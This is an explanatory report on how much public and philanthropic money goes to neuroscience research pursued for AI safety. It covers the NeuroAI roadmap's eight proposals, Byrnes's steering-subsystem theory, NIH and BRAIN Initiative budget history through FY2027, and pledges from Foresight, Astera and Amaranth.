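# Funding and neglectedness of neuroscience research for AI safety

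## What safety-motivated neuroscience is

Governments spend billions of dollars a year on neuroscience, the study of the brain and nervous system, mostly to improve health. Funding for neuroscience aimed at AI safety is a tiny fraction of that.

AI safety is research that aims to make AI systems helpful to people and keep them from doing harm. Some researchers and donors in the field think that studying the brain could help. Safety-motivated neuroscience is brain research that people fund or conduct at least partly because it may help make advanced AI safe. The definition depends on motive, so the research can use any method, such as recording from electrodes in a monkey's brain, scanning a person playing a game, or running a psychological experiment that measures only behaviour. The definition excludes ordinary medical research. It also excludes most of NeuroAI, the field where neuroscience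 and AI overlap, because people in that field have mostly wanted to make AI systems more capable. Grants with mixed motives count, so totals based on this definition are more likely to overstate safety-motivated funding than understate it.

### Why the brain might help

The human brain is the only known general intelligence, and people often cooperate despite their failings. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) attribute both facts to the brain's architecture and the way it learns. They argue that evolution built strong constraints on behaviour into the brain so that people could learn from a society and take part in it. If researchers found out what these constraints are and how neurons implement them, engineers might be able to build something similar into AI.

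One attraction is robustness, the ability to cope with unfamiliar or misleading inputs. A change that no person would notice can make an image classifier confidently label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave, but human vision does not fail in this way.

Safety-motivated neuroscience also studies the brain's reward circuits. Engineers often train an AI system to maximise a single number, and a capable system that pursued one goal without limit could do great damage. People have many drives, and several of them fade as they are satisfied. Water, for example, is strongly rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being rewarding once they have drunk enough. An AI system with drives like these might have less reason to push any one goal to an extreme.

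In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggests social instincts as an inspiration for AI alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. He observes that social species cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and that people harnessed those instincts when they domesticated animals. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) draws on other features of the mammalian brain. It proposes adding actions, a structure of reusable parts and a memory for single episodes to today's large models, and lists safety and interpretability among the expected benefits.

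Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. They therefore propose copying robust perception and the capacity for cooperation, but not aggression or bias.

### Eight proposals and what each would need

Three of the roadmap's authors, including both lead authors, worked at the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder of neuroscience and longevity research. They wrote partly for AI safety funders who were considering neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight proposals, many of them early-stage and often described in blog posts, white papers and short talks.

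- Model a sensory system in software and find out why it is so hard to fool. This needs long recordings of neurons. To capture 80% of what is predictable in their responses to natural images, the authors extrapolate a need for about 3 hours of recording in the primary visual cortex of a macaque, 8 hours in that of a mouse and 26 hours in a higher visual area of the macaque.
- Simulate a whole animal, brain and body, with a model that learns from its neural activity and behaviour. This needs wireless recordings from freely moving animals, and cameras that track their posture in three dimensions.
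- Simulate a brain from the bottom up, neuron by neuron. This needs connectomes, which are wiring diagrams that show the neurons of a nervous system and the connections between them, together with measurements of how each type of cell behaves.
- Build a formal model of how people think, in modules that engineers can inspect one at a time. This needs mostly behavioural experiments, in which the same people perform many different tasks.
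- Fine-tune AI systems on brain data, so that they imitate the way a person reaches a decision as well as the decision itself. This needs ten hours or more of recording per person, during moral choices, cooperation and similar behaviour.
- Train AI systems in stages that follow the order of evolution, from movement to social life and tool use. This proposal, by Zador, needs knowledge of that order more than it needs new recordings.
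- Infer what the brain's learning optimises, including its reward functions. This needs maps of the circuits that feed the brain's dopamine neurons, and comparisons across species.
- Use the methods of neuroscience for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an artificial neural network. This needs neuroscientists' analytical tools and little new data from brains.

Five of the eight depend on animals, microscopes or scanners, so they need new funding for experiments. The other three, the behavioural models, the evolutionary stages and interpretability, depend on them much less. Interpretability hardly fits the definition of safety-motivated neuroscience, because it usually studies artificial networks. Including it would mean including a good deal of ordinary AI safety research.

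Because nobody can yet forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety, Mineault and colleagues recommend investing in research at every level of description in parallel, from the problem a brain solves down to the behaviour of its cells. They see data and tools as the bottleneck. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while they cite an estimate that the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. They think money and a concerted effort could shorten the doubling time for electrodes to 2 years.

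They would give the large projects to a national laboratory, a start-up, a research non-profit or a focused research organization (FRO), which is a time-limited non-profit with full-time staff that builds one scientific tool or dataset. One such project, which they think is feasible within seven years, is a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons. They would leave smaller questions, such as whether brain data can make image classifiers more robust, to university laboratories. They also point out that good tools and data would speed up neuroscience in general, whatever their effect on AI. This wider benefit makes the projects easier to justify, but it also makes them harder to classify as safety research.

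### A learning system and a steering system

Adam Marblestone, another co-author of the roadmap, works at Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches FROs. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he describes a more specific version of the hope, taken from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety.

In Byrnes's account, the brain has two parts. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth, but over a lifetime it learns to model the world, make plans and predict how well they will work. Mineault and colleagues report that Byrnes roughly estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch in this way. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of it in advance. It runs the innate reflexes and sends the learning subsystem training signals that reward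 food, warmth, play, exploration and company. AI researchers would call these signals reward or loss functions. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have mastered much of the rest of machine learning but have explored reward and loss functions far less.

On this account, when a scientist feels shame at making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, the shame comes largely from the steering subsystem. But she learned the concept of an admired colleague from experience, and no gene can specify it, so the question is how a fixed circuit can react to it.

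Byrnes's answer is a set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as the one for goosebumps, flight or crying. Connections that improve the prediction persist, and the others weaken. Over time, the assessor comes to respond to the learned concepts that occur with that signal. The steering subsystem doesn't represent those concepts, but it can then use the assessor's output as a cue for reward.

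Byrnes uses laughter as one worked example. He proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason for alarm, as when someone tickles a baby. Experimenters have found such circuits in tickled rats. In his account, a Thought Assessor learns to predict the laughter, at first from tickling and peekaboo and later from increasingly abstract mixtures of safety and threat, until an adult laughs at a joke or out of nerves.

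On the same account, kindness would arise in a similar way, with certain innate signals acting through certain assessors to attach reward to learned ideas, such as the idea of a friend. Someone who knew which signals and assessors do this could try to design a comparable reward system for an AI that learns continuously. To find them, Marblestone would compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He expects this to require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

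He cautions that neuroscientists have not yet validated the details of Byrnes's theory, though several findings on reward and social behaviour in mice, songbirds and flies agree with it. He also writes that the theory is relevant to AI safety mainly if general AI turns out to have a brain-like design, and that it has little to offer if large language models reach general AI without one.

### How funders choose

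Who would pay for such work depends on how each kind of funder decides what to support. A public agency works within the purposes a legislature sets, invites applications, and relies on outside scientists to judge their merit. A foundation follows the interests of its donor or board, and its staff can approach a researcher and agree on a grant without an open competition. A company funds research its managers expect to improve its products or reduce its risks, and may keep the results private.

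A health agency has to justify a map of the mouse brain by its value for health, while a foundation can fund the same map for its relevance to AI.

### Three tests for counting a project

That difference makes it hard to say which projects count. A project passes the motive test if AI safety was part of the funder's reason for awarding the grant. It passes the aim test if the researcher names AI safety as a purpose of the work in her application, papers or public statements. It passes the usefulness test if its result advances an AI safety question, whatever the funder or researcher intended.

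Suppose a laboratory maps a mouse connectome with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a second case, an AI safety donor pays the same laboratory for the same map. In a third, a theorist who does no experiments reads published neuroscience to study how an AI system might acquire its motives.

| Case | Funder's motive | Researcher's stated aim | Usefulness of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
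| Mouse connectome, health agency pays | No | Usually no | Unknown for years |
| Same connectome, AI safety donor pays | Yes | Depends on the laboratory | Same as in the first case |
| Theorist who reads published neuroscience | Yes, if a funder pays for safety reasons | Yes | Unknown, and dependent on other people's data |

The two connectomes are the same data, so they get the same result under the usefulness test but different results under the motive test. The second could pass or fail the aim test, since a laboratory that has always wanted to map the mouse brain can accept the donor's money, do exactly what it had planned and never mention AI.

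Byrnes is an example of the theorist. He describes himself as an AI alignment researcher with a particular focus on brain algorithms, so his work passes the aim test. He is a research fellow at Astera, a private non-profit, and whether his salary passes the motive test depends on why Astera pays it. If he worked unpaid, there would be no salary for the motive test to count, although the research would be the same.

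His case also shows that research can be useful to AI safety without being motivated by it. In support of Byrnes's theory, the essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where the steering subsystem should be. Cell atlases of this kind come largely from the BRAIN Initiative, a US public programme for tools and large datasets to study the brain. Work that fails the motive test has already been modestly useful as evidence in an argument about AI safety.

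The motive test suits donors' money best, because funders often publish their reasons for a grant, whereas its usefulness may take decades to show. Where the funder gives no reason, the researcher's stated aim is the next best evidence, but it is weaker because applicants write their aims with the funder in mind. Totals for public neuroscience need none of the three tests, because they include everything the budgets pay for. The usefulness test applies to a separate quantity, the usable share, which is the fraction of general neuroscience spending that would advance a given AI safety question even if no one intended it to.

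## Public neuroscience budgets and the BRAIN Initiative

NIH is the main public funder of neuroscience in the United States. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025), an analysis for the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, found that NIH's neuroscience grants rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024. Over the same years, neuroscience's share of NIH grant money to outside researchers grew from 17.3% to 28.4%. Europe and China also have public brain research programmes, and a 2022 estimate put worldwide neuroscience spending at about $20 billion a year.

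Mesa links the American growth to large projects that several NIH institutes run together, and to an ageing population. Robert Roskoski, director of the Blue Ridge Institute for Medical Research, found that medical schools' funding from the National Institute on Aging rose by 178% between 2011 and 2020. Much of the $10.5 billion therefore goes to work on dementia and other diseases, and very little has an obvious connection to AI.

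The total is an estimate, because NIH does not set a budget for neuroscience as such. It reports spending by topic after the fact, in *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), a table with 332 categories. Text-mining software matches projects to the categories using terms that NIH's scientists chose, and one project can count in several. A study of memory loss in old age might count under neuroscience, ageing and dementia, so adding the categories together would count some projects more than once. Mesa counted only grants, while NIH's table also includes contracts and research in the agency's own laboratories.

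Comparisons over time also need care because NIH (2026) changed its method for FY2025 to reduce double counting, which lowered the reported totals for some categories. Where the change made a difference of 2% or more, the agency also recalculated the figures for FY2023 and FY2024. It provides no estimates by category for FY2026 or FY2027, citing "evolving changes in the administration priorities".

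Budgets for single institutes are firmer because Congress sets them in law. For FY2026, the budget of the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke rose from $2.69 billion to $2.8 billion, while that of the National Institute of Mental Health fell from $2.27 billion to $2.19 billion. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* reports these figures from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The neurological institute's increase includes $90 million for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, according to the *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science societies. COSSA describes the other institutes' budgets as flat or slightly higher, so the fall at the mental health institute may depend on what each analyst counted. Both institutes' budgets overlap with Mesa's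 $10.5 billion, so adding them to it would count some money twice.

### Two streams of money

Within this total, the BRAIN Initiative comes closest to the investment in tools and data that Mineault and colleagues recommend in their roadmap. It started with about $100 million a year and has funded more than 1,500 projects. Its 2024 budget of $402 million equaled less than 4% of NIH's neuroscience grants that year.

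Congress funds the NIH BRAIN Initiative in two ways, according to the initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. It provides base funding, which it can raise or lower each year, through the budgets of the ten NIH institutes and centres that jointly run the programme. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a supplement for FY2017 to FY2026, in amounts that vary by year but were fixed in advance. For FY2026, the Senate's bill allocated half of the supplement, $97.5 million, to the neurological institute and half to the mental health institute, according to *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

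The table gives both streams in millions of dollars. The figures up to FY2025 are from the NIH BRAIN Initiative, and those for FY2026 are from The Transmitter. The last row is a projection.

| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 | |
| FY2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 | +10% |
| FY2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 | −41% |
| FY2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 | −20% |
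| FY2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 | +34% |
| FY2027, if the base stays flat | 234 | 0 | 234 | −45% |

### The swap of FY2023

In FY2023 the BRAIN Initiative's Cures Act supplement rose by $298 million, from $152 million to $450 million. Congress cut the programme's base funding by $238 million the same year, so four-fifths of the increase replaced base funding, and the total budget rose by only $60 million.

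A budget rule probably explains the swap. The Cures Act money sits in an NIH account that is effectively exempt from the limits on discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress decides each year. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* describes the exemption. By paying for BRAIN from this account, Congress could spend more on other programs without exceeding the limits. This is an inference from the rule, as NIH does not say why Congress cut the base.

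The supplement was due to drop to $172 million in FY2024 and $91 million in FY2025, and Congress left the base at $230 million in both years. The programme's budget fell by $278 million in FY2024 and another $81 million in FY2025. The scheduled drops in the supplement fully account for both year-on-year losses.

Compared with FY2022, before the swap, the supplement was $20 million higher in FY2024, but the programme's total was $218 million lower because Congress had not restored the base funding it cut. If the base had stayed at $468 million, BRAIN would have had $640 million in FY2024 and $663 million in FY2026. The timing of the fall was therefore set in 2016, but Congress determined its size by cutting the base in FY2023 and keeping that cut in each budget since.

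The Transmitter reported that, because of the FY2024 loss, researchers learned by email that the BRAIN grants they had applied for no longer existed and that more recent proposals were also unlikely to succeed. Under the same schedule, the account that holds the Cures Act money fell from $1,085 million to $407 million that year, which was the main reason NIH's overall budget shrank for the first time since FY2013.

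### What FY2027 looks like without the supplement

The last year of Cures Act funding ended on 30 September 2026. If Congress keeps base funding at $234 million, that will be BRAIN's entire budget for FY2027. It would be 45% below FY2026 and 66% below the FY2023 peak, before adjusting for inflation.

In the spring of 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the BRAIN Initiative in a letter organised by the American Brain Coalition, an advocacy group (The Transmitter, *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*). The sum is exactly twice the FY2026 base and matches the FY2022 base, so the signatories were in effect asking Congress to undo the swap. The request would give the programme 9% more than it had in FY2026 but 31% less than at its peak.

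Just to keep the total at $429 million, Congress would have to raise base funding by $195 million, or 83%. The increase is only about 0.4% of NIH's budget, but base funding counts against the spending limits, while the Cures Act money effectively did not. Appropriators would therefore have to give less to something else or raise the total for health research.

### Cuts that the White House asked for

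News stories about cuts to neuroscience often refer to the budget request that the White House sends to Congress each year. The request is a proposal, and it cuts no funding unless Congress adopts it.

The Trump administration requested $27.9 billion for NIH in FY2026, nearly 40% less than the year before, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Senate advances bills rejecting Trump’s efforts to slash research funding*. It also wanted to reduce NIH's 27 institutes and centres to eight, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). Congress rejected both changes. The act that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 gave NIH $47.2 billion, $415 million more than in FY2025, and added $4 million to the BRAIN Initiative's base funding.

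The FY2027 request was for a smaller cut of $5.2 billion, or about 11%. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the proposed cuts to biomedical research "inexplicable" at a hearing in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The House committee's bill would instead raise NIH's budget by 0.2%, according to Rock-Torcivia's *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (2026).

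The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research outside medicine, has faced requests for deeper cuts. Its budget matters for AI safety because NSF supports cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, learn and reason. The roadmap's proposal for a formal model of human thinking relies mostly on the kind of experiments that cognitive scientists run.

For FY2026 the White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a 57% cut. House and Senate negotiators released a compromise bill that provided $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. NSF's position for FY2027 is weaker than NIH's. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee adopted a bill with a 31% cut to a group of science agencies that includes NSF, though Mondaq expects negotiations with the Senate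 to narrow the gap. Cognitive science could lose money even if NSF's total budget stayed flat, because the agency could move funds to other priorities. The Senate's FY2026 proposal for NSF already included investments in AI and quantum information.

### Fewer grants from the same money

Laboratories can also lose funding in a year when the budget rises. Mesa (2025) found that NIH awarded 37% fewer new neuroscience grants in FY2025 than its average over the previous nine years, even though it spent nearly its whole budget (*NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*). A later article in The Transmitter describes the 37% as a fall from the previous year, but the original analysis used the nine-year average.

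One cause is that NIH now pays for some multi-year grants in full at the start, whereas it used to pay for most of them one year at a time. Each new grant paid in full uses up more of the current year's budget.

Suppose an agency has $50 million a year, and each of its grants costs $1 million a year for five years. If it pays annually, it can keep 50 grants running and start ten new ones each year. Then it decides to pay for all new grants in full upfront. In the first year it still owes $40 million to 40 older grants, and the remaining $10 million pays for only two new ones. As the older grants end, the number of new grants rises to four, six, eight and, in the fifth year, ten. Over those five years, the agency has still spent $50 million a year but has started 30 grants instead of 50.

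Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, calls upfront payment "sort of a de facto way of cutting the NIH". The example supports him for the transition years, but it also suggests that the number of new grants should recover if NIH holds the share of upfront payments steady, because NIH won't have to pay for those grants again in later years. The FY2026 act lets the agency continue upfront payment at the 2025 level. In the summer of 2025, Senate appropriators had gone further, with a provision to stop the White House budget office from funding NIH grants this way, Axios (2025) reported.

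NIH's figures for all fields show a similar pattern. Between FY2024 and FY2025, spending on R01-equivalent grants, the agency's standard awards for a single research project, rose by 4.1%, according to NIH (2026). The number of new and renewed awards fell by 22%, from 7,000 to 5,471, and the average award grew by 9.5%. An applicant's chance of success dropped from 18.7% to 13.0%. Upfront payment cannot explain all of that drop, because applications also rose by 12%.

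NIH has been slow to commit its funds, too. WXXI News reports that it ran about 44 days behind its usual pace in FY2025 and was still 42 days behind in early July 2026, when it had committed only about half of the year's budget. Jennifer Troyer, a former NIH official, describes an extra stage of review that stopped awards she had already signed. NIH has also lost staff who processed awards. At Troyer's old institute, the number of grants-management specialists fell from 11 to three.

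The BRAIN Initiative has shortened the time it gives applicants. On 31 August 2026 it announced the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, which offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators, and gave applicants 38 days to apply. One former recipient called a month to apply "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The grants require close coordination and data sharing, so a short window favours groups that already work together. The deadline would be especially hard to meet for a newcomer from AI safety who first had to find partners with an animal laboratory.

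In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* directed the departments and agencies that the bill funds, including NIH, to give applicants at least 60 days to apply for most funding opportunities, where practicable, and to publish a list of the calls they plan for the next six months. Such statements are not legally binding, but appropriators use them to tell agencies what they expect.

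### The unfinished FY2027 budget

FY2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a final budget for NIH. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its health and education bill in June by 34 votes to 28, along party lines. The bill gives more than half of the increase in discretionary funding to NIH's institutes for cancer and neurological disorders, and cuts almost $160 million from its institutes for alcohol and drug research. The committee's Democrats note in a summary that the bill contains no Cures Act money.

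The Senate's version followed on 16 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its funding bills. WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects* reports that the bill proposes $49 billion for NIH, based on a summary from Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for it. The article lists amounts for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, opioids and other subjects, but none for BRAIN. The $234 million figure is still a projection from last year's base.

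The increase from FY2026 to the $49 billion may be much smaller than the apparent $1.8 billion, because NIH totals differ in what they include. In 2025, for example, FABBS reported the $48.7 billion in a Senate bill as a $400 million increase, even though it gave the earlier level as $47.3 billion.

Until Congress agrees on a final bill, a stopgap law keeps federal spending at last year's levels. It runs until 11 December, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). Many Democrats want to extend it into the new year, when they will have majorities in both chambers.

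Whether the stopgap continues any of the expired supplement depends on its wording. Read literally, "last year's levels" would include $195 million of Cures Act money at an annual rate, or roughly $38 million for the 72 days to 11 December. In the most recent precedent, however, the full-year stopgap for FY2025, Congress kept most of NIH at its previous level but added a special provision lowering the Cures Act account to the amount scheduled for that year. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the resulting loss to brain research and precision medicine at $280 million. No amount is scheduled for FY2027, so a similar provision would leave BRAIN with only its base funding. A longer stopgap is therefore a poor substitute for the $468 million that the 150 organisations want, even if it protects NIH's total.

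The White House budget office wants new rules that would give political appointees more control over federal grantmaking. Congress has blocked the rules until at least 11 December, and Education Week reports that the Senate's bill does not appear to extend the block.

### What the programme sets out to fund

The BRAIN Initiative says it will continue to give priority to tools, technologies and other resources that speed up discovery across NIH's neuroscience. It also wants to train researchers who are early in their careers and to secure the future of its largest projects:

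- The BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network catalogues the types of cell in the brain.
- BRAIN CONNECTS maps the connections between neurons.
- The Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access develops ways to reach particular types of cell.
- Brain Behavior Quantification and Synchronization, a newer programme, studies how the brain controls behaviour.

AI safety is not among these priorities. The programme's stated justification is a better understanding of the healthy brain and future treatments for people with brain disorders. But its projects are producing the kind of data that the roadmap's simulations of brains and whole animals would need. A smaller BRAIN budget could slow that work for all users of the data, including the few who use it to think about AI.

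NIH is increasingly interested in AI. It named AI research as a priority in its August 2025 funding strategy, and WXXI News found that projects on machine learning and AI received $468 million more in 2025 than in 2024. (This figure matches the BRAIN request by coincidence.) Since NIH's purpose is health, most of this money presumably supports AI as a tool for medicine and biology, so the increase is little evidence that the agency would fund research on making AI safe.

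After outside scientists score applications for BRAIN grants, NIH ranks the best ones by their relevance to its priorities. A researcher who wanted to map the hypothalamus to test Byrnes's theory of human motives could win a grant because of the map's value to neuroscience, but its value to AI safety would not improve her application's ranking.

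## How much philanthropy spends on neuroscience for AI safety

There is no official count of private money for safety-motivated neuroscience, so an estimate has to start from funders' announcements, grant lists and tax returns. Donors describe their reasons in different ways, and the estimate here therefore uses three counts, each of which includes the one before it:

- The strict count covers grants whose stated purpose is AI safety.
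- The middle count adds projects for which safety is one of several stated purposes.
- The broad count adds tools that safety researchers want but that donors pay for mainly for other reasons, such as medicine.

The strict count is at most a few million dollars a year. The middle and broad counts are probably between $60 million and $100 million, and most of that is one donor's pledge.

### Grants made for the sake of AI safety

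The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, has the clearest case for inclusion in the strict count. It has asked for proposals that use neuroscience and neurotechnology to address AI safety, either by making AI systems more like the brain or by helping people keep up with AI. Its examples include the roadmap's idea of fine-tuning AI on brain data, and "lo-fi" brain emulations, which imitate how a person thinks without copying the brain's full structure. It also wants secure brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which connect the brain directly to a machine.

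The Foresight Institute publishes totals for its whole AI programme but no breakdown by area. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) gives a planned total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million in awards a year. By 2026 the annual total had fallen to about $3 million, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that advertises grants.

Foresight's actual payments may be much lower. Grantable's *AI for Science & Safety Grants*, which draws on Foresight's tax return for 2024, lists 11 grants totaling $779,000 that year. Nearly all of the money went to recipients in three US states. The total may leave out grants abroad, since Foresight's past neurotechnology grantees include researchers in London and Okinawa.

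If neurotechnology received a quarter of the money, it would get about $0.2 million of the 2024 payments, or up to $1.4 million of the 2025 plan. The current programme suggests a sum near the bottom of that range. Whole-brain emulation is one of three topics in one of three streams in the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which closes on 31 October 2026. Splitting $3 million evenly across streams and topics would give it about $330,000, enough to pay for three to eleven grants at the call's typical size of $30,000 to $100,000.

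The purpose of these grants has also become less clear. Foresight now presents the stream that includes brain emulation as work that a good transition to advanced AI would make possible, which sounds more like a benefit of AI safety than a way to achieve it. But the strict count still includes these grants because Foresight still judges applications partly by how much they would reduce existential risks from AI (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

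Some other work probably belongs in the strict count too, but its cost is unknown. AE Studio, a software consultancy, funds alignment research from its consulting profits. The salaries of the roadmap's lead authors at Amaranth and of Byrnes at Astera may also count. An allowance of $2 million a year for this work would cover ten people at $200,000 each. Adding it to the top of Foresight's range gives a strict count of $0.2 million to $3.4 million a year.

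### What the large AI safety donors add

Funders with much larger AI safety budgets seem to add little funding for neuroscience. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn. None of the listed recipient names or grant purposes refers to neuroscience. The closest match by name is Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, with a recommended $1.01 million.

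Nearly all the grants are for general support, so a recipient could still spend part of its grant on brain research. The fund asked twelve evaluators to estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation, but it doesn't list rejected applicants. Neuroscience projects may have scored badly, or few may have applied.

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, also funds AI safety on a large scale. Its grants under *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* include two to groups that are not neuroscience laboratories: $1.56 million for the operating expenses of Timaeus, which studies artificial neural networks, and $775,000 for the InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley.

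Open Philanthropy also gave $1.1 million in general support to Convergent Research, some of whose FROs work in neuroscience. It classified the grant under Abundance & Growth, which is separate from its AI risk programme. Convergent could spend the money on any of its fields, so the estimate leaves it out.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a third possible source, is closing. EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund, which will focus mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. A project on brain data could presumably qualify as technical safety, but the estimate includes no such funding.

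The strict count is so small that one missed grant of $1 million a year from any of these funders would raise the bottom of the range sixfold.

### Astera's two pledges

The middle count depends mostly on the Astera Institute, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the biologist Seemay Chou founded in 2020. In December, Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects. Her team will record neural activity on a large scale during many kinds of behaviour and try to work out the code the brain uses. It will then write patterns in that code into the brain to test whether they change the subject's perception as predicted.

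Astera expects the programme to lead to new ways of building and steering AI, a theory of conscious experience, and better brain interfaces for patients. It hopes the resulting AI systems will be more efficient and "naturally aligned with human cognition".

The second pledge came two months later, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026). McCaleb committed more than $1 billion over the next decade to brain-inspired research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks. He wants this AGI to be "safe, efficient and aligned", and lists unsolved alignment problems among his reasons for looking beyond today's AI designs.

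Astera didn't say in either announcement whether the $600 million is part of the $1 billion. In Forbes' *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), the two sums are separate, which makes $160 million a year. Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026) gives only one figure, more than $1 billion over ten years for research, fellowships and investments. If that is the whole commitment, it averages about $100 million a year. Forbes interviewed McCaleb, so its version is more likely to be right.

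Safety is one of Astera's aims, but its own descriptions don't support including the pledges in the strict count. Astera's *Neuro & AGI* lists AI safety as one of three efforts, alongside neuroscience and neuro-AI, and doesn't break down the money between them. Astera's *Neuro-AI* describes a search for efficient, human-like intelligence and doesn't give safety as a purpose. Astera's older *AGI Program* describes safety as a hoped-for contribution, since the research might reveal that a particular brain-like AI is much safer, or much more dangerous, than the alternatives.

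McCaleb argues that AI would be safer if it worked more like a human brain, because people would have a better chance of understanding it. Neuroscientists would first have to understand the brain, and Astera acknowledges that they don't yet know how it produces intelligence. The work could also make AGI arrive sooner, before anyone has made it safe. Astera once promised to weigh the safety implications before publishing results or code, while McCaleb now stresses open science and argues that withholding insights would be worse for progress on AGI. These concerns don't change the classification, which is based on donors' aims rather than their chances of success.

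Much of the AGI pledge will pay for machine learning rather than research on brains. George's team will design and train AI systems, using Tsao's results as one source of ideas. Most such work falls outside safety-motivated neuroscience, so the main estimate includes only the $600 million, or $60 million a year. Including the AGI programme would add another $100 million.

Both yearly figures are averages of pledges, and spending will probably start lower. George told Forbes that he hopes to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. At $100 million a year, that would be over $3 million per researcher, which is hard to spend without a very large computing budget. The pledges total about 41% of McCaleb's fortune, which he made in cryptocurrency and which Forbes estimates at $3.9 billion.

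Little of this money may be open to outside applicants. McCaleb and Chou (2026) explain in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that they hire staff, sign contracts, run competitions and invest in companies as well as give grants. A university laboratory could apply to Foresight for work on brains and AI safety, but not for the budget of Tsao's in-house team.

### Amaranth and the Enigma Project

The Amaranth Foundation's money also comes from cryptocurrency. Its founder, James Fickel, was an early investor in Ethereum. Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg reported that Fickel had put more than $200 million into start-ups and university laboratories, aiming to extend healthy life and prepare for life alongside AI. His investments include a company that tests drugs on donated brains and another that develops a longevity drug for dogs.

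The Amaranth Foundation's own total is lower. On an undated page, *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*, the foundation reports that it has donated or committed over $50 million to neuroAI, brain ageing, the genetics of centenarians and new neurotechnologies. It doesn't split this sum by subject, and some of the $200 million is Fickel's investments in companies, so neither total can be used as a figure for AI safety spending.

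Amaranth's $30 million grant to the Enigma Project at Stanford University is large enough to count separately. The project is building a detailed AI model of the brain. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes training models with about a billion parameters on what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does. The researchers want a general-purpose tool for understanding brain function.

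Fickel also told Vance that a digital version of the brain might help researchers give AI systems values and ways of representing the world similar to people's. Safety was therefore part of Fickel's motive, so the grant belongs in the middle count even though the laboratory describes its aim as neuroscience. Vance doesn't say how long the grant lasts, but over three to five years it would come to between $6 million and $10 million a year.

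### Brain-mapping tools with medical sponsors

E11 Bio, a focused research organization launched by Convergent Research, is developing a cheaper way to map connectomes. Mapping the fruit fly's brain cost more than $40 million, and about 95% of that went to people correcting errors in the software's tracing of neurons, according to Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*. E11 Bio gives each neuron a random combination of protein tags that acts as a barcode. It then swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show fine detail. If the software loses track of a neuron's thin fibres between one image and the next, the barcode shows which pieces belong together.

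With these tools, E11 Bio hopes to work with others to deliver a whole mouse connectome in five years for $100 million, compared with the Wellcome Trust's earlier estimate of $10 billion. The $100 million is a target for a future project, not E11 Bio's current budget.

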